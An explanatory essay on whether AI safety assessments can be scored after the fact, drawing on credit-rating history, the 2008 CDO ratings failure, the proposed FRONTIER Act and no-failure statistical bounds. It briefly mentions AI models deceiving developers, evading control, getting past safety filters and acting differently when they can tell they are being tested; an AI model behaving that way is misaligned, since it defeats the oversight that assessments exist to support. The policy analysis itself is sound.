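# Can AI safety assessments be scored after the fact without a record of failures?

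## What would it mean to score an AI safety assessment after the fact?

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and those judgements can be checked later. By the time a bond matures, the borrower has either paid as promised or defaulted. An AI safety assessment is a published judgement, by a developer or an outside body, of how dangerous an AI system is or how well its safeguards work, and it has no set date by which the outcome is known. Suppose an assessment puts a model's risk of causing a catastrophe at "very low", and two years pass without one. The model may have been safe, or it may have been dangerous but, by chance, not have caused a catastrophe.

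Suppose the evaluator (the developer, a private organisation or a government institute) meant that the chance of catastrophe over the two years was 0.1%, but the true chance was 5%. There would still be no catastrophe in 95% of cases, and the assessment would look sound. If the evaluator had been right, there would be no catastrophe in 99.9% of cases. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another, is 0.999 divided by 0.95, or about 1.05. Two years without a catastrophe should therefore barely change the view of a reader who was undecided between the two figures. A single bond that pays on time is just as uninformative, but a rating agency can be judged on thousands of bonds.

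### Calibration and ranking power

Those thousands of bonds make up an outcome record, which matches past assessments with what later happened to the things assessed. Such a record can test two separate abilities.

A credit agency might rate 1,000 borrowers, giving 800 an upper grade, which means a 1% chance of default within five years, and 200 a lower grade, which means a 10% chance. If those probabilities are accurate, about 8 borrowers in the upper grade and 20 in the lower will default in that time. If the actual numbers are close to these, the agency has good calibration, which is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

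Now suppose that 40 upper-grade and 60 lower-grade borrowers default, which are rates of 5% and 30%. The agency still has ranking power, the ability to put riskier cases below safer ones, because lower-grade borrowers defaulted six times as often. But it understated the risk fivefold in the upper grade and threefold in the lower. The grades would still have helped a lender choose between two borrowers, but a lender who relied on the 1% to decide how much money to set aside for losses would have set aside too little. Conversely, an agency that gave all 1,000 borrowers a 2.8% chance of default, and then saw 28 default, would have perfect calibration but no ranking power.

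The agency with 100 defaults looks lenient. A lenient evaluator states less risk than the evidence available at the time supports, whether from self-interest, weak methods or error. A bad outcome alone does not prove leniency, since an unforeseeable recession might have caused most of those defaults. Failures with a shared cause, called correlated failures, tend to happen together or not at all, so 1,000 borrowers provide far less evidence than 1,000 independent tests would. AI models from one developer often share training methods and safeguards, so their failures may be correlated too.

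A record also needs an agreed event to count and a probability to compare with the count, stated as a number rather than as "very low". The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on federal oversight of the most capable AI models, offers one candidate for the event. It defines a catastrophic risk by a single incident to which a model materially contributes and which kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given help with a weapon that was not publicly available, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. This definition is about as precise as that of a default, though a dispute over whether a model "materially" contributed could take years to resolve.

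### Five kinds of claim

An assessment that ends in "very low risk" usually relies on several intermediate claims, and later events provide much more evidence about some of them than about others. The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of claim | Example | What could test it later |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | It cannot break into a well-defended network unaided | Someone gets it to do so |
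| How it tends to behave | It does not deceive its developer | Records of real use; later tests |
| Whether safeguards work | Filters block requests for help with weapons | Someone gets past the filters |
| Whether people followed procedures | The developer kept to its own safety policy | Inspection of documents; interviews with staff |
| How probable a catastrophe is | The chance is very low | Catastrophes, or their absence across a great many comparable systems |

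Every row of the table except the last can have partial ground truth, an observable fact that tests part of an assessment but not its claim about catastrophe. One success refutes the statement that a model cannot do something, but a hundred failures do not prove it, because the testers may have used the wrong instructions or given the model poor tools. Millions of real conversations could show how often a model behaves in a given way, but the developer holds the logs, and a model may act differently when it can tell that it is being tested. A known break-in is clear evidence that a safeguard failed, but the count of break-ins omits any that nobody noticed.

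Claims about procedure are the easiest to check, since an auditor can settle them from documents without waiting for anything to go wrong. But confirming them also proves the least, because a developer can fully comply with a weak safety policy. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes this distinction in its account of the FRONTIER Act. One outside body would judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, and another would certify only that the developer had followed its own policy.

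An estimate of the probability of catastrophe depends on the assessment's claims about capabilities, behaviour, safeguards and procedures, and on a judgement about the world outside the model, such as how many people would try to misuse it and how capable they are. An evaluator who wrongly states that a model cannot help to build a weapon has probably understated the probability too. But an evaluator can be right about all the other claims and still be badly wrong about the probability.

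Near misses and planted faults can also provide evidence before a disaster happens. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but was stopped or happened to end harmlessly. A planted fault is a defect that someone deliberately puts into a system to see whether an assessor finds it.

### Who makes the assessments

Developers assess their own models. Some publish periodic risk reports, in which they estimate the catastrophic risk from their AI systems and argue for that estimate. Private organisations also test models, among them METR, a nonprofit that has relied on donations rather than on fees from the companies it evaluates. Governments run and fund institutes that assess models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

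An evaluator may depend on a developer for access as well as payment. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. When developers do give evaluators deeper access, they usually do so under individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Even an evaluator that takes no fee may therefore want to stay on good terms with the developer in order to get access again.

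Brundage and colleagues propose a remedy they call frontier AI auditing. Independent experts with deep and secure access to non-public information would verify developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover whole companies, including models used only internally. Brundage and colleagues set out four assurance levels. The lowest, which they describe as the peak of current practice, relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. At the highest, the auditor could rule out material deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Higher levels would give firmer answers about capabilities, safeguards and procedures, but would not by themselves produce outcomes to compare with a stated probability of catastrophe.

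The proposal does allow for some future scoring. Its auditing system would learn from real-world outcomes, and it recommends that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public analysis of how good the audits and auditors are. It also calls for an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation. Several of its many authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations that already assess AI models and could expect more work under such a system.

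### Licensed verifiers and the FRONTIER Act

Legislatures have gone further with a related idea, in which the state would set the safety outcomes it wants and license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to check developers against them. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces its progress. Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 with a pilot scheme for up to five verifiers, and Virginia ordered a study. A California bill that would have given certified developers protection from lawsuits failed.

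The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would require developers to retain a licensed verifier if they have revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Smaller developers, down to $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in such spending, would need only a yearly audit of compliance with their own safety policies. OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

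The bill is not law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was introduced on July 23, 2026 and referred the same day to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology, with no further action as of September. *No AI regulation until next year* (Mark, 2026) reports that on September 16 Brett Guthrie, who chairs Energy and Commerce, would not commit to a date for a committee vote on a bipartisan AI proposal and thought the vote might not come until the next year.

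The U.S. House of Representatives bill would create records that could be used to score assessments. Verifiers would report at least every six months on whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, and both verifiers and developers would keep the full reports for at least five years. Developers would also have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control over one. The official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce, could then match incidents with earlier assessments. Outsiders would find this much harder, because they would get redacted assessments and an annual summary of incidents with the names removed.

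Verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. They would therefore need some view of how probable a catastrophe is, which is the claim that later events test worst. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the weakness and the developer had failed to fix it. This could happen without a catastrophe, but somebody would then have to find the inadequacy by other means and be surer of that finding than of the verifier's. If a catastrophe did happen, the victims would have little chance of holding the verifier to account in court, because the bill makes licensed verifiers immune from suit except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury.

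### When the assessed party chooses the assessor

Under the schemes that AI Frontiers examined, developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers. In finance, this arrangement is called issuer-pays, because companies that issue bonds choose and pay the agencies that rate them. The FRONTIER Act would forbid developers to make a compliance auditor's fee depend on the result, but a developer that disliked the result could still hire a different auditor next time. For licensed verifiers, the act would leave conflicts of interest to later regulations.

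Assessors are usually expected to avoid leniency because nobody believes the verdicts of an assessor known to be lenient, but this works only if readers can discover the leniency. Defaults eventually exposed it in the mortgage ratings that failed in 2008. Without an outcome record, a strict evaluator and a lenient one publish similar-looking reports, and neither sees a catastrophe. The developer, which knows its own systems and has talked to both evaluators, may be the only party able to tell them apart, and it has a reason to prefer the lenient one.

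A developer can get an understated risk estimate from an honest evaluator, because honest evaluators disagree. Suppose five of them would put a model's risk at 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%, and the evidence supports 1%. If the developer can guess which one would give the lowest estimate and hires it, the public sees 0.2%, one-fifth of the risk the evidence supports.

Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent this kind of shopping, and disclosure of financial ties. They also want an urgent search for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The advocacy group ARI (2026) would start with government examiners and bring in private verifiers only once the market is robust enough to resist capture by the industry. A public examiner does not depend on developers for business, although it can also misjudge a model.

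Immature methods leave plenty of room for error in safety assessments. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that evaluations that reliably measure what their designers intend are notoriously hard to build. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that one blueprint for federal rules relies on methods that do not yet exist for its severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits. Errors could overstate risk as easily as understate it, but overstatements would be more likely to be corrected. A developer that thinks an assessment is too harsh has the motive and inside knowledge to contest it, and the frontier auditing proposal would give companies a formal chance to correct factual mistakes. When an assessment is too mild, the people who would want it corrected are mostly outside the company and cannot see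 what the evaluator missed.

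## How did defaults expose generous credit ratings, and how long did it take?

Investors who bought mortgage securities before 2007 learned what the rating agencies had missed only when homeowners stopped paying. Moody's alone then made about 45,000 downgrades in 21 months. When those investors bought, the three large agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, had decades of default figures, but mostly for a different kind of debt.

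### How a default study works

Each year S&P Global publishes a study of how well its corporate ratings have performed. The edition that runs to the end of 2024 covers 23,831 companies, going back to the end of 1980, and 3,556 defaults. (Defaults fell by a further 19% in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Defaults Down, Credit Quality Up*.)

The analysts list every company that has a rating on January 1 of a given year and group them by rating, from AAA, the highest, through AA, A, BBB, BB and B to CCC and below. Ratings of BBB and up are "investment grade" and the rest are "speculative grade". The membership of this list, which S&P calls a static pool, never changes. A company that S&P later upgrades or downgrades still counts under its January 1 rating. The analysts then count how many companies in each group default within one year, two years, and so on.

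A new pool starts every January, so most companies belong to several. In S&P's example, a company gets a BB rating in mid-1986, falls to B in 1988, loses its rating in 1990 and defaults in 1993. It counts as a BB default in the pools of 1987 and 1988 and as a B default in those of 1989 and 1990. S&P tries to follow companies even after their ratings end, which matters because more than half of the 23,831 companies no longer have a rating. Some ratings ended because the companies had repaid their debts, but others ended because the companies got into difficulties and stopped giving S&P information.

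Deciding what counts as a default also takes judgement. S&P includes missed payments, bankruptcies and distressed exchanges, in which a struggling company gives its lenders something worth materially less than it had promised. Distressed exchanges made up 59% of the 145 defaults in 2024, so an agency that left them out would have reported fewer than half as many.

The analysts calculate the average default rate over several years by multiplying the survival rates for each year. On average, 3.5% of speculative-grade companies default in the first year, and 3.4% of the survivors default in the second. So 93.2% survive both years (96.5% × 96.6%), and the two-year default rate is 6.8%.

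The pool of January 1, 2020 had these results after five years. The last two columns add up the shares from the bottom grade up.

| Rating at the start | Companies | Defaults by end of 2024 | Default rate | Share of all companies, running total | Share of all defaults, running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCC and below | 236 | 151 | 64.0% | 3.3% | 35.4% |
| B | 2,056 | 222 | 10.8% | 32.0% | 87.6% |
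| BB | 1,283 | 43 | 3.4% | 49.9% | 97.7% |
| BBB | 1,823 | 10 | 0.5% | 75.4% | 100% |
| A | 1,431 | 0 | 0% | 95.4% | 100% |
| AA | 324 | 0 | 0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| AAA | 8 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

S&P measures ranking power with the Gini ratio, which is calculated from those last two columns. A curve plots the running share of defaults against the running share of companies. If ratings were unrelated to default, the lowest-rated 32% of companies would account for about 32% of the defaults, and the points would lie near the diagonal. They actually account for 88%, so the curve rises well above it. The Gini ratio is the area between the curve and the diagonal, divided by the whole area above the diagonal, which a perfect ranking would fill. It is zero if the ratings are no better than chance. For the 2020 pool, joining the points with straight lines gives about 69%, close to S&P's five-year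 average of 71.7%.

The ratio falls as the period gets longer, from an average of 82.9% over one year to 69.2% over seven, because highly rated companies have more time to deteriorate. It also varies widely when there are few defaults. The one-year ratio for financial firms has a standard deviation of 19.6 percentage points, compared with 5.8 for other companies. S&P Global's *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025) shows that in 2024 the three-year ratio for financial firms rose from 77.9% to 82.0%, while the five-year ratio fell from 84.1% to 78.7%.

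The Gini ratio measures only how well ratings rank companies by risk, so it cannot reveal leniency. It would still be 69% for the 2020 pool if every grade's default rate had been a third higher. Calibration is also hard to check because S&P states that its ratings do not imply any specific probability of default, which leaves no promised figure to compare with the 10.8% for B-rated companies. A single year would not be a fair test either, since 0.25% of B-rated companies defaulted in 2007 and 10.87% in 2009. To find generous ratings, critics have had to compare different kinds of debt with the same rating, or compare an agency's ratings with its own written standards.

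### The same letters on different debts

According to S&P Global's investor fact book, an average of 0.34% of companies rated AAA have defaulted within five years. For AAA structured finance securities, the figure is 3.49%, about ten times as high.

Structured finance means pooling loans, such as mortgages, and selling investors claims on the payments, divided into layers called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the highest loses money only after the tranches below it have lost everything, which is how a pool of risky loans can produce AAA securities.

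The corporate default rate counts companies, while the structured finance rate counts one originally AAA security per deal. AAA companies are scarce, and none has ever defaulted in a year that it began with that rating, so the 0.34% comes from companies that lost their AAA rating before they defaulted. The structured finance rate is an average over 1976 to 2024, which combines quiet decades with the mortgage boom. These differences are unlikely to explain a tenfold gap, but we can't tell from the average when the ratings became too generous or when anyone could have known.

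### From the boom to the downgrades

Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, used Moody's records of 179,760 structured finance tranches to trace what happened. Many of the worst performers were collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs, which are pools of debt divided into tranches. The debts in a CDO may themselves be tranches of mortgage pools. The dates and counts below come from their paper.

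| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1999 | Issuers sell the first CDOs made from other structured securities |
| 2000 | Issuers sell 9,353 structured tranches of all kinds |
| From 2003 | Subprime and other non-standard mortgages, together with tranches of other CDOs, become the main contents of such CDOs |
| 2000–2006 | Moody's makes only 184 downgrades of residential mortgage securities in seven years |
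| December 2005 | S&P updates its CDO method and puts 35 tranches on watch; 14 of the 18 deals involved had no other rater |
| 2006 | Sales of new structured tranches peak at 47,055 |
| July 2007 | The credit crisis begins and sales of new CDOs start to fall |
| 2007 | Moody's downgrades 6,801 tranches, up from 885 in 2006 |
| January 1 to September 22, 2008 | Moody's downgrades 29,545 tranches |
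| February 2009 | Financial institutions' write-downs reach $520 billion, of which CDOs made from structured securities account for $218 billion |

The figure of 184 makes the years before 2007 look a little calmer than they were, because Moody's had a separate category for securities backed by home-equity loans, which included many subprime mortgages. In 2006 those securities had 290 downgrades, more than any other type, but that was still a small number in a market of more than 70,000 rated tranches.

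Benmelech and Dlugosz count 36,346 downgraded tranches in 2007 and 2008, but this total adds the two yearly figures, so it counts a tranche twice if Moody's downgraded it in both years. Moody's also downgraded some tranches several times in one year. If each downgrade counts separately, there were 986 in 2006, 8,109 in 2007 and 36,880 in the first nine months of 2008. AAA tranches accounted for 11,327 of the downgrades in 2008.

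The downgrades were also unusually large. The average cut to structured ratings grew from 2.5 notches (steps on the rating scale) in 2006 to 4.7 in 2007 and 5.6 in 2008. In 2002, a terrible year for corporate bonds, Moody's lowered 30% of those it rated, by an average of 1.8 notches. Benmelech and Dlugosz took the larger cuts as a sign that the structured ratings had been inflated from the start. That is a reasonable inference, but a sudden collapse in house prices could also have produced large cuts to ratings that were fair when Moody's gave them.

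Generous ratings on individual securities were exposed quickly. Of the tranches that fell by eight notches or more, 86% were issued in 2006 or later, so Moody's had downgraded them within three years. Among companies that default, the median time from first rating to default is 4.0 years, according to S&P Global's corporate study. The mortgage ratings failed faster because one event hit many of them at once.

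Benmelech and Dlugosz also looked for signs that issuers had shopped around for the most generous agency. After adjusting for type of security and year of issue, they found that tranches with a single rater were 6.1 percentage points more likely to have been downgraded. Among AAA tranches, the gap between one rater and two was 13.8 points. Without the adjustment, the pattern was reversed because the mix of securities differed. By January 2008, the agencies had downgraded 12.8% of tranches with one rater and 21.8% of those with three. Shopping cannot fully explain the collapse in ratings, because more than 80% of tranches had at least two raters, and their ratings collapsed too.

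### Why the earlier record looked good

*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) explains the central weakness with a pool of two bonds. Each bond should pay $1 and has a 10% chance of paying nothing. The issuer sells a junior claim, which fails if either bond defaults, and a senior claim, which fails only if both do. If the defaults are unrelated, the senior claim fails 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. If the bonds always default together, it fails 10% of the time, and neither claim is safer than a single bond.

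Most real cases fall in between. If p is the chance that one bond defaults and ρ is the correlation between the two defaults, the chance that both default is p² + ρp(1 − p). With p at 10%, this is 2.8% for a correlation of 0.2 and 5.5% for a correlation of 0.5. An agency that assumed no correlation would have put it at 1%, understating the risk of the senior claim by a factor of about three or more than five, respectively. Each bond's default rate is 10% whatever the correlation, so a record of single defaults, however long, does not reveal ρ. Estimating ρ requires seeing whether defaults cluster, and that requires data from some bad years.

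Coval and colleagues note that subprime mortgages had little history of defaults to study. Lenders made $96.8 billion of them in 1996 and about $600 billion in 2006, when they were 22% of all new mortgages. House prices rose for most of that period, so a borrower who could not keep up the payments could often sell the house or refinance, and a weak loan could be repaid in full and recorded as a success. When prices fell, many borrowers owed more than their houses were worth. Coval and colleagues argue that the rating agencies had naively extrapolated from good years.

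The large number of securities probably made the evidence look stronger than it was. In Benmelech and Dlugosz's sample, a CDO made from structured securities held about 150 of them on average. But about 70% of these holdings were residential mortgage and home-equity securities, and most of the rest were tranches of other CDOs. About three-quarters of all the holdings dated from 2005 and 2006. Thousands of ratings therefore depended on American house prices over a few years.

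Some people objected at the time. S&P's model for CDOs of corporate debt assumed no correlation between companies in different industries. In 2005, analysts at Wachovia Securities called this "outdated and implausible" and said that such a generous assumption made S&P's dominant share of the market unsurprising. Their criticism concerned corporate CDOs rather than mortgages and did not stop the boom, but it shows that an outsider could challenge an assumption without waiting for defaults.

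Repeated pooling magnified small errors in the estimated chance of default. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, giving each bond a 5% chance of default over five years and setting the correlation within each pool at 0.2. They divided each pool into three tranches, combined the 40 middle tranches into a new pool, and divided that into tranches too, creating a CDO-squared. Its middle tranche earned an AAA rating. But if the bonds' chance of default was 7.5%, the correct rating was BBB−, the lowest investment grade, and at 10% the tranche lost half its expected payoff. On average, a pool of 100 bonds would have five defaults at 5% and seven or eight at 7.5%, a difference that could easily be due to luck.

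The top tranche of an original pool held up far better in the same simulation. When the chance of default doubled to 10%, its correct rating dropped from AAA to A+, but its expected payoff fell by only 0.01%.

### What was visible before the defaults

Researchers can also test an agency's ratings against its own written rules. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) uses data from one of the three large agencies on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. For each CDO, it compares the share that the agency rated AAA with the share that the agency's own model would have allowed.

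The agency granted AAA ratings to a larger share of the CDO than the model allowed in 84% of cases, and the average difference across the sample was 12.1 percentage points. The adjustments were largest for CDOs with the smallest model shares. In the bottom fifth by model share, the model allowed 42.6% at AAA and the agency granted 69.4%. In the top fifth there was almost no adjustment.

An analyst may have good reason to adjust a model's result, since the model can leave out factors such as an experienced manager or insurance on the CDO. Griffin and Tang checked for these factors and found that they did not explain the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments later had more downgrades.

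Griffin and Tang also found that the agency had not kept to its own definition of AAA. Of the AAA CDOs that closed between January 1997 and March 2007, only 1.4% met the agency's reported default-risk standard for that grade. More than nine in ten met only the standard for AA, one grade lower. Most new CDOs began to comply exactly around April 1, 2007. By then, this form of leniency had lasted ten years, and the mass downgrades had barely started. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had applied both its model and its standards as written, the AAA tranches would on average have been rated BBB and been worth 20.1% less.

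The banks that put CDOs together were well placed to notice generous ratings, because they had free access to the agencies' software and often knew the likely result before they asked for a rating. Many investors had little reliable information before a deal closed.

A rating agency assesses a CDO more than once. One group of analysts deals with the bank and assigns the rating, and another group, called surveillance, monitors the CDO afterwards with the same model. Griffin and Tang's companion study, *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared the assumptions that the two groups had used in the model for 355 CDOs on which surveillance had reported within 180 days of the rating.

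In surveillance, the agency used a higher measure of correlation in 58.6% of cases and a lower one in 38.9%. It judged the debts in the pool to be at least one notch worse in 36.8% of cases and at least one notch better in 9.9%. As a result, its estimate of the pool's losses under severe stress was about 5% higher on average. Even this small increase mattered because CDOs often had only just enough protection to qualify for their ratings. Based on the surveillance figures, 19.7% of the CDOs had at least one AAA tranche that failed the agency's test for AAA, and the agency had not downgraded those tranches by the date of the surveillance report.

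Some of the gap may have innocent explanations, since CDO managers often had not finished buying the debts when the agency assigned the rating, and the mortgage market was deteriorating by 2007. But Griffin and Tang also found the gap among CDOs whose pools were complete or nearly so, and among those rated before 2007. The gap in correlation was near zero in the early years and widened from 2005 to 2007. Griffin and Tang attribute the pattern to conflicts of interest, because the group that dealt with the banks was the more optimistic one. That is plausible, but they infer it from one agency's files, and the data do not show what the analysts were thinking.

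The larger the increase in the correlation measure, the more notches a CDO's AAA tranches later lost, but the revised view of the debts' quality did not predict downgrades. Without those later downgrades, Griffin and Tang could have shown that the rating group had been more optimistic than its colleagues and that the agency had broken its own rules, but not which group was right. Internal inconsistency is an early warning of leniency, but here outcomes were needed to confirm it.

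Market prices provided another early signal. In January 2006 the data company Markit launched the ABX indexes, which track the cost of insuring mortgage securities against default. Each index covers securities with one rating issued in one half-year, so anybody could follow a particular grade from day to day. The index for BBB securities from the first half of 2007 peaked at 98.35, but Coval and colleagues report that it had dropped to about 5 cents on the dollar by August 2008. The difference between grades had also nearly vanished by September 25, 2008, when the index for A-rated securities from late 2006 was at 8.54 and the one for BBB was at 5.35.

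These prices moved long before most of the eventual defaults, but the indexes for securities issued in 2006 did badly only from the summer of 2007, when the agencies were also beginning to downgrade. Earlier prices had largely reflected the same mistake as the ratings. In their companion study, Griffin and Tang found that the interest rates on new CDOs did not seem to reflect the less favourable assumptions that surveillance would soon adopt, and Coval and colleagues argue that buyers of senior tranches accepted too little extra interest for the risk. Investors who rely on a rating to judge risk will not correct it through the prices they pay. Prices can also fall too far in a panic, because some owners have to sell for whatever they can get.

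### Downgrades, defaults and losses

Whether the mortgage ratings were wrong depends on whether you count downgrades, defaults or losses. A downgrade is a change in the agency's opinion. It comes early, but the agency is judging its own work and can delay a downgrade or overreact. A default is a failure to pay what was promised, however small the shortfall. A loss is the money the investor never gets back.

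Suppose investors hold 100 securities of $100 each, all rated AAA. They lose 2% of their money if every security ends up $2 short, and also if two become worthless and the other 98 pay in full, but the first case has 100 defaults and the second has two. Whether defaults or losses are the fair test of a rating depends on what the rating meant. S&P's ratings concern the probability of default, while Moody's concern the expected loss.

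Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, tracked the payments on mortgage securities issued up to 2008 without government backing. By the end of 2013, those rated AAA had lost 2.3% on average. Ospina and Uhlig concluded that the misrating of AAA securities had been modest, and they challenged the common view that bad ratings were a major cause of the crisis.

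An average loss of 2.3% is more than 20 times what a AAA rating implied, and closer to the bottom of investment grade than to the top. As Coval and colleagues describe it, Fitch's CDO model assumed that about 0.02% of the best corporate bonds, those rated AAA, would default each year, and about 0.75% of those rated BBB−. If investors recover half their money after a default, the expected loss over ten years is roughly 0.1% for AAA bonds and 3.6% for BBB− bonds.

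On the other hand, an expected loss is an average over good times and bad, and Ospina and Uhlig measured losses in an exceptionally severe housing crash. An expected loss of 0.1% would have been exactly right if such a crash occurred in one period out of 23 and AAA securities lost nothing in the others, but the ratings were far too generous if it occurred in one out of five. One crash is not enough evidence to tell which frequency is closer to the truth.

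The studies disagree partly because they cover different securities. Ospina and Uhlig examined mortgage securities, whose top tranches had thick protection against losses, while Griffin and Tang examined CDOs, many of them made from the weaker tranches of mortgage pools. The simulation by Coval and colleagues produced the same contrast, with tiny losses at the top of the original pools and ruinous losses in the CDO-squared. Of 30 AAA tranches in CDOs of structured securities that Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007, 27 had fallen to speculative grade by 2008. The typical AAA mortgage security may therefore have been only moderately overrated, and the typical AAA tranche of a mortgage CDO badly overrated.

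Final defaults took much longer than the downgrades. Mortgages can run for 30 years, and a damaged security may keep making some payments for much of that time. The United States still had 897 structured finance defaults in 2024, according to S&P Global Ratings. The rise in the default rate that year came largely from American mortgage securities left over from the subprime crisis, according to *结构融资* (2025) by 标普信评, S&P's ratings company in China. Most of these securities were rated CC, close to the bottom of the scale, so their defaults were expected. Waiting for a complete record of defaults before judging the ratings of 2006 would therefore have taken more than 18 years.

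### Publishing the record, and acting on it

In the United States, the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act, signed in September 2006 near the peak of the boom, required agencies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to supply statistics on how their ratings perform. Under SEC rules adopted in 2014, each registered agency must publish default rates and rating changes over one, three and ten years, in a standard form and free on its website. It must also publish the histories of individual ratings, after a delay of up to one year if the issuer paid for the rating and up to two years otherwise. The European Union set up a central public database for similar purposes.

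A standard form matters because an agency compiling its own record has many choices, such as whether to count a distressed exchange as a default and how to treat companies whose ratings have ended. S&P revises its corporate data back to 1980 with every edition, and warns that readers cannot compare static pools from different editions. Outsiders can redo the count if they have individual rating histories, but the agency doesn't have to change its standards when the result is embarrassing.

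For decades, rating agencies rated municipal bonds, which American states, cities and other public bodies issue, more harshly than corporate bonds. In 2008 the House Committee on Financial Services published figures from Moody's showing that 0.03% of municipal bonds rated A had defaulted, against 0.52% of corporate bonds rated Aaa, Moody's highest rating. In *Credit Ratings Across Asset Classes*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Hund (2017) found that over 30 years of Moody's ratings, municipal bonds defaulted much less often than corporate bonds with the same rating, and structured securities defaulted more often.

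Ratings can still rank municipal bonds very well against one another. S&P Global Ratings counted only eight municipal defaults in 2024 and four in 2023, and reports an average one-year Gini ratio of 94% for borrowers outside the housing sector. But a rating that was too low still cost a city money, either in higher interest or in bond insurance.

So the borrowers had both a financial reason to dispute their ratings and the figures to do it with. Yet Moody's and Fitch moved municipal ratings onto the scale they used for companies only in 2010, after Connecticut's attorney general had sued all three large agencies over the practice and members of Congress had proposed a law against it. This delay is a reason to doubt that an AI developer's complaints would quickly correct an assessment that overstated its risk.

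## How much can a record without catastrophes reveal?

Governments and banks rarely default, so a bank that lends to them can go for years without a loss and still have to state how risky its loans are. It can calculate how high the risk would have to be to make a record with no losses unlikely, but it can't conclude from that record that the risk is zero. The same calculation works for AI systems that have not caused a catastrophe.

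### The no-failure bound

Suppose that n cases each have the same chance p of failing, and that they are independent, meaning that one failure makes the others neither more nor less likely. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)^n. This chance shrinks as p rises, and statisticians commonly draw the line where it reaches 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives the upper bound on p at 95% confidence:

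p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When none of 800 borrowers default, the 95% upper bound on the default rate is 0.37%. When none of 30 AI systems cause a catastrophe, the bound on the catastrophe rate is about 9.5%. If the true rate were higher than that, the chance of at least one catastrophe among the 30 would have been more than 95%.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) mentions research on more than 30 frontier systems (the most capable of their time) over two years, so 30 is a realistic number of systems to consider. If each had spent a year in use without a catastrophe, the yearly chance of one per system could still be nearly one in ten, which is too high to call "very low". It could also be one in a million. A clean record rules out high rates but does not help to choose among the lower ones.

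When n is large, the bound is close to 3/n, so it takes about 3,000 clean cases to support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1%, and 30,000 for 0.01%. Ruling out a high failure rate takes few cases. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on AI systems trained by trial and error, puts the requirement at about 45 clean runs to show, at 90% confidence, that a system fails less than 5% of the time.

Aviation is at the other extreme, with a standard of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a similar procedure for AI. A public authority would first make the political choice of what failure rate is acceptable, then certify a system only if the upper bound on its failure rate was no higher than that. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing by sampling alone that a program fails at most once in a billion runs takes roughly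 three billion runs without a failure. Programmers can avoid most of those runs if they can prove that nearly all of the program is correct, but nobody has a comparable proof of how a large language model will behave.

### Loans with no defaults

*Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (Pluto and Tasche, 2005) adapted the bound to banks, whose own estimates of default risk were becoming more important under new international rules known as Basel II. Banks without defaults to count often took a figure from a rating agency's scale or an internal one. Pluto and Tasche wanted a cautious figure based on the bank's own record.

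In their example, a bank has 100 borrowers in grade A (the best), 400 in grade B and 300 in grade C, and none defaults in a year. They assume the grades are in the right order, so A is no riskier than B, and B is no riskier than C. The most pessimistic view of A under this assumption is that all three grades are equally risky. All 800 borrowers then count as one group, which gives a bound of 0.37% for A. For B, the most pessimistic view is that B is as risky as C, which gives a group of 700 and a bound of 0.43%. The bound for C uses only its own 300 borrowers and is 0.99%.

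The method thus produces different figures for the three grades from a record with no failures only because it assumes that the bank's ranking is sound. Similarly, if an AI evaluator had sorted 30 systems into three grades of ten and none had failed, the bounds would be 9.5%, 14% and 26%, whether or not the sorting had any merit.

Pluto and Tasche then drop the assumption of independence. A year without defaults may mean that the borrowers are sound, or only that the economy was. In their model, the value of each borrower's assets changes over the year by

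√ρ · S + √(1 − ρ) · ξ

where S is the state of the economy, which is the same for everyone, and ξ is the borrower's own luck. Both follow the standard normal distribution, the usual bell curve. A borrower defaults if the change falls below a threshold, which the model sets so that the average chance of default is p. The number ρ is the asset correlation. When it is zero the economy has no effect, and when it is one, all the borrowers default together or none does.

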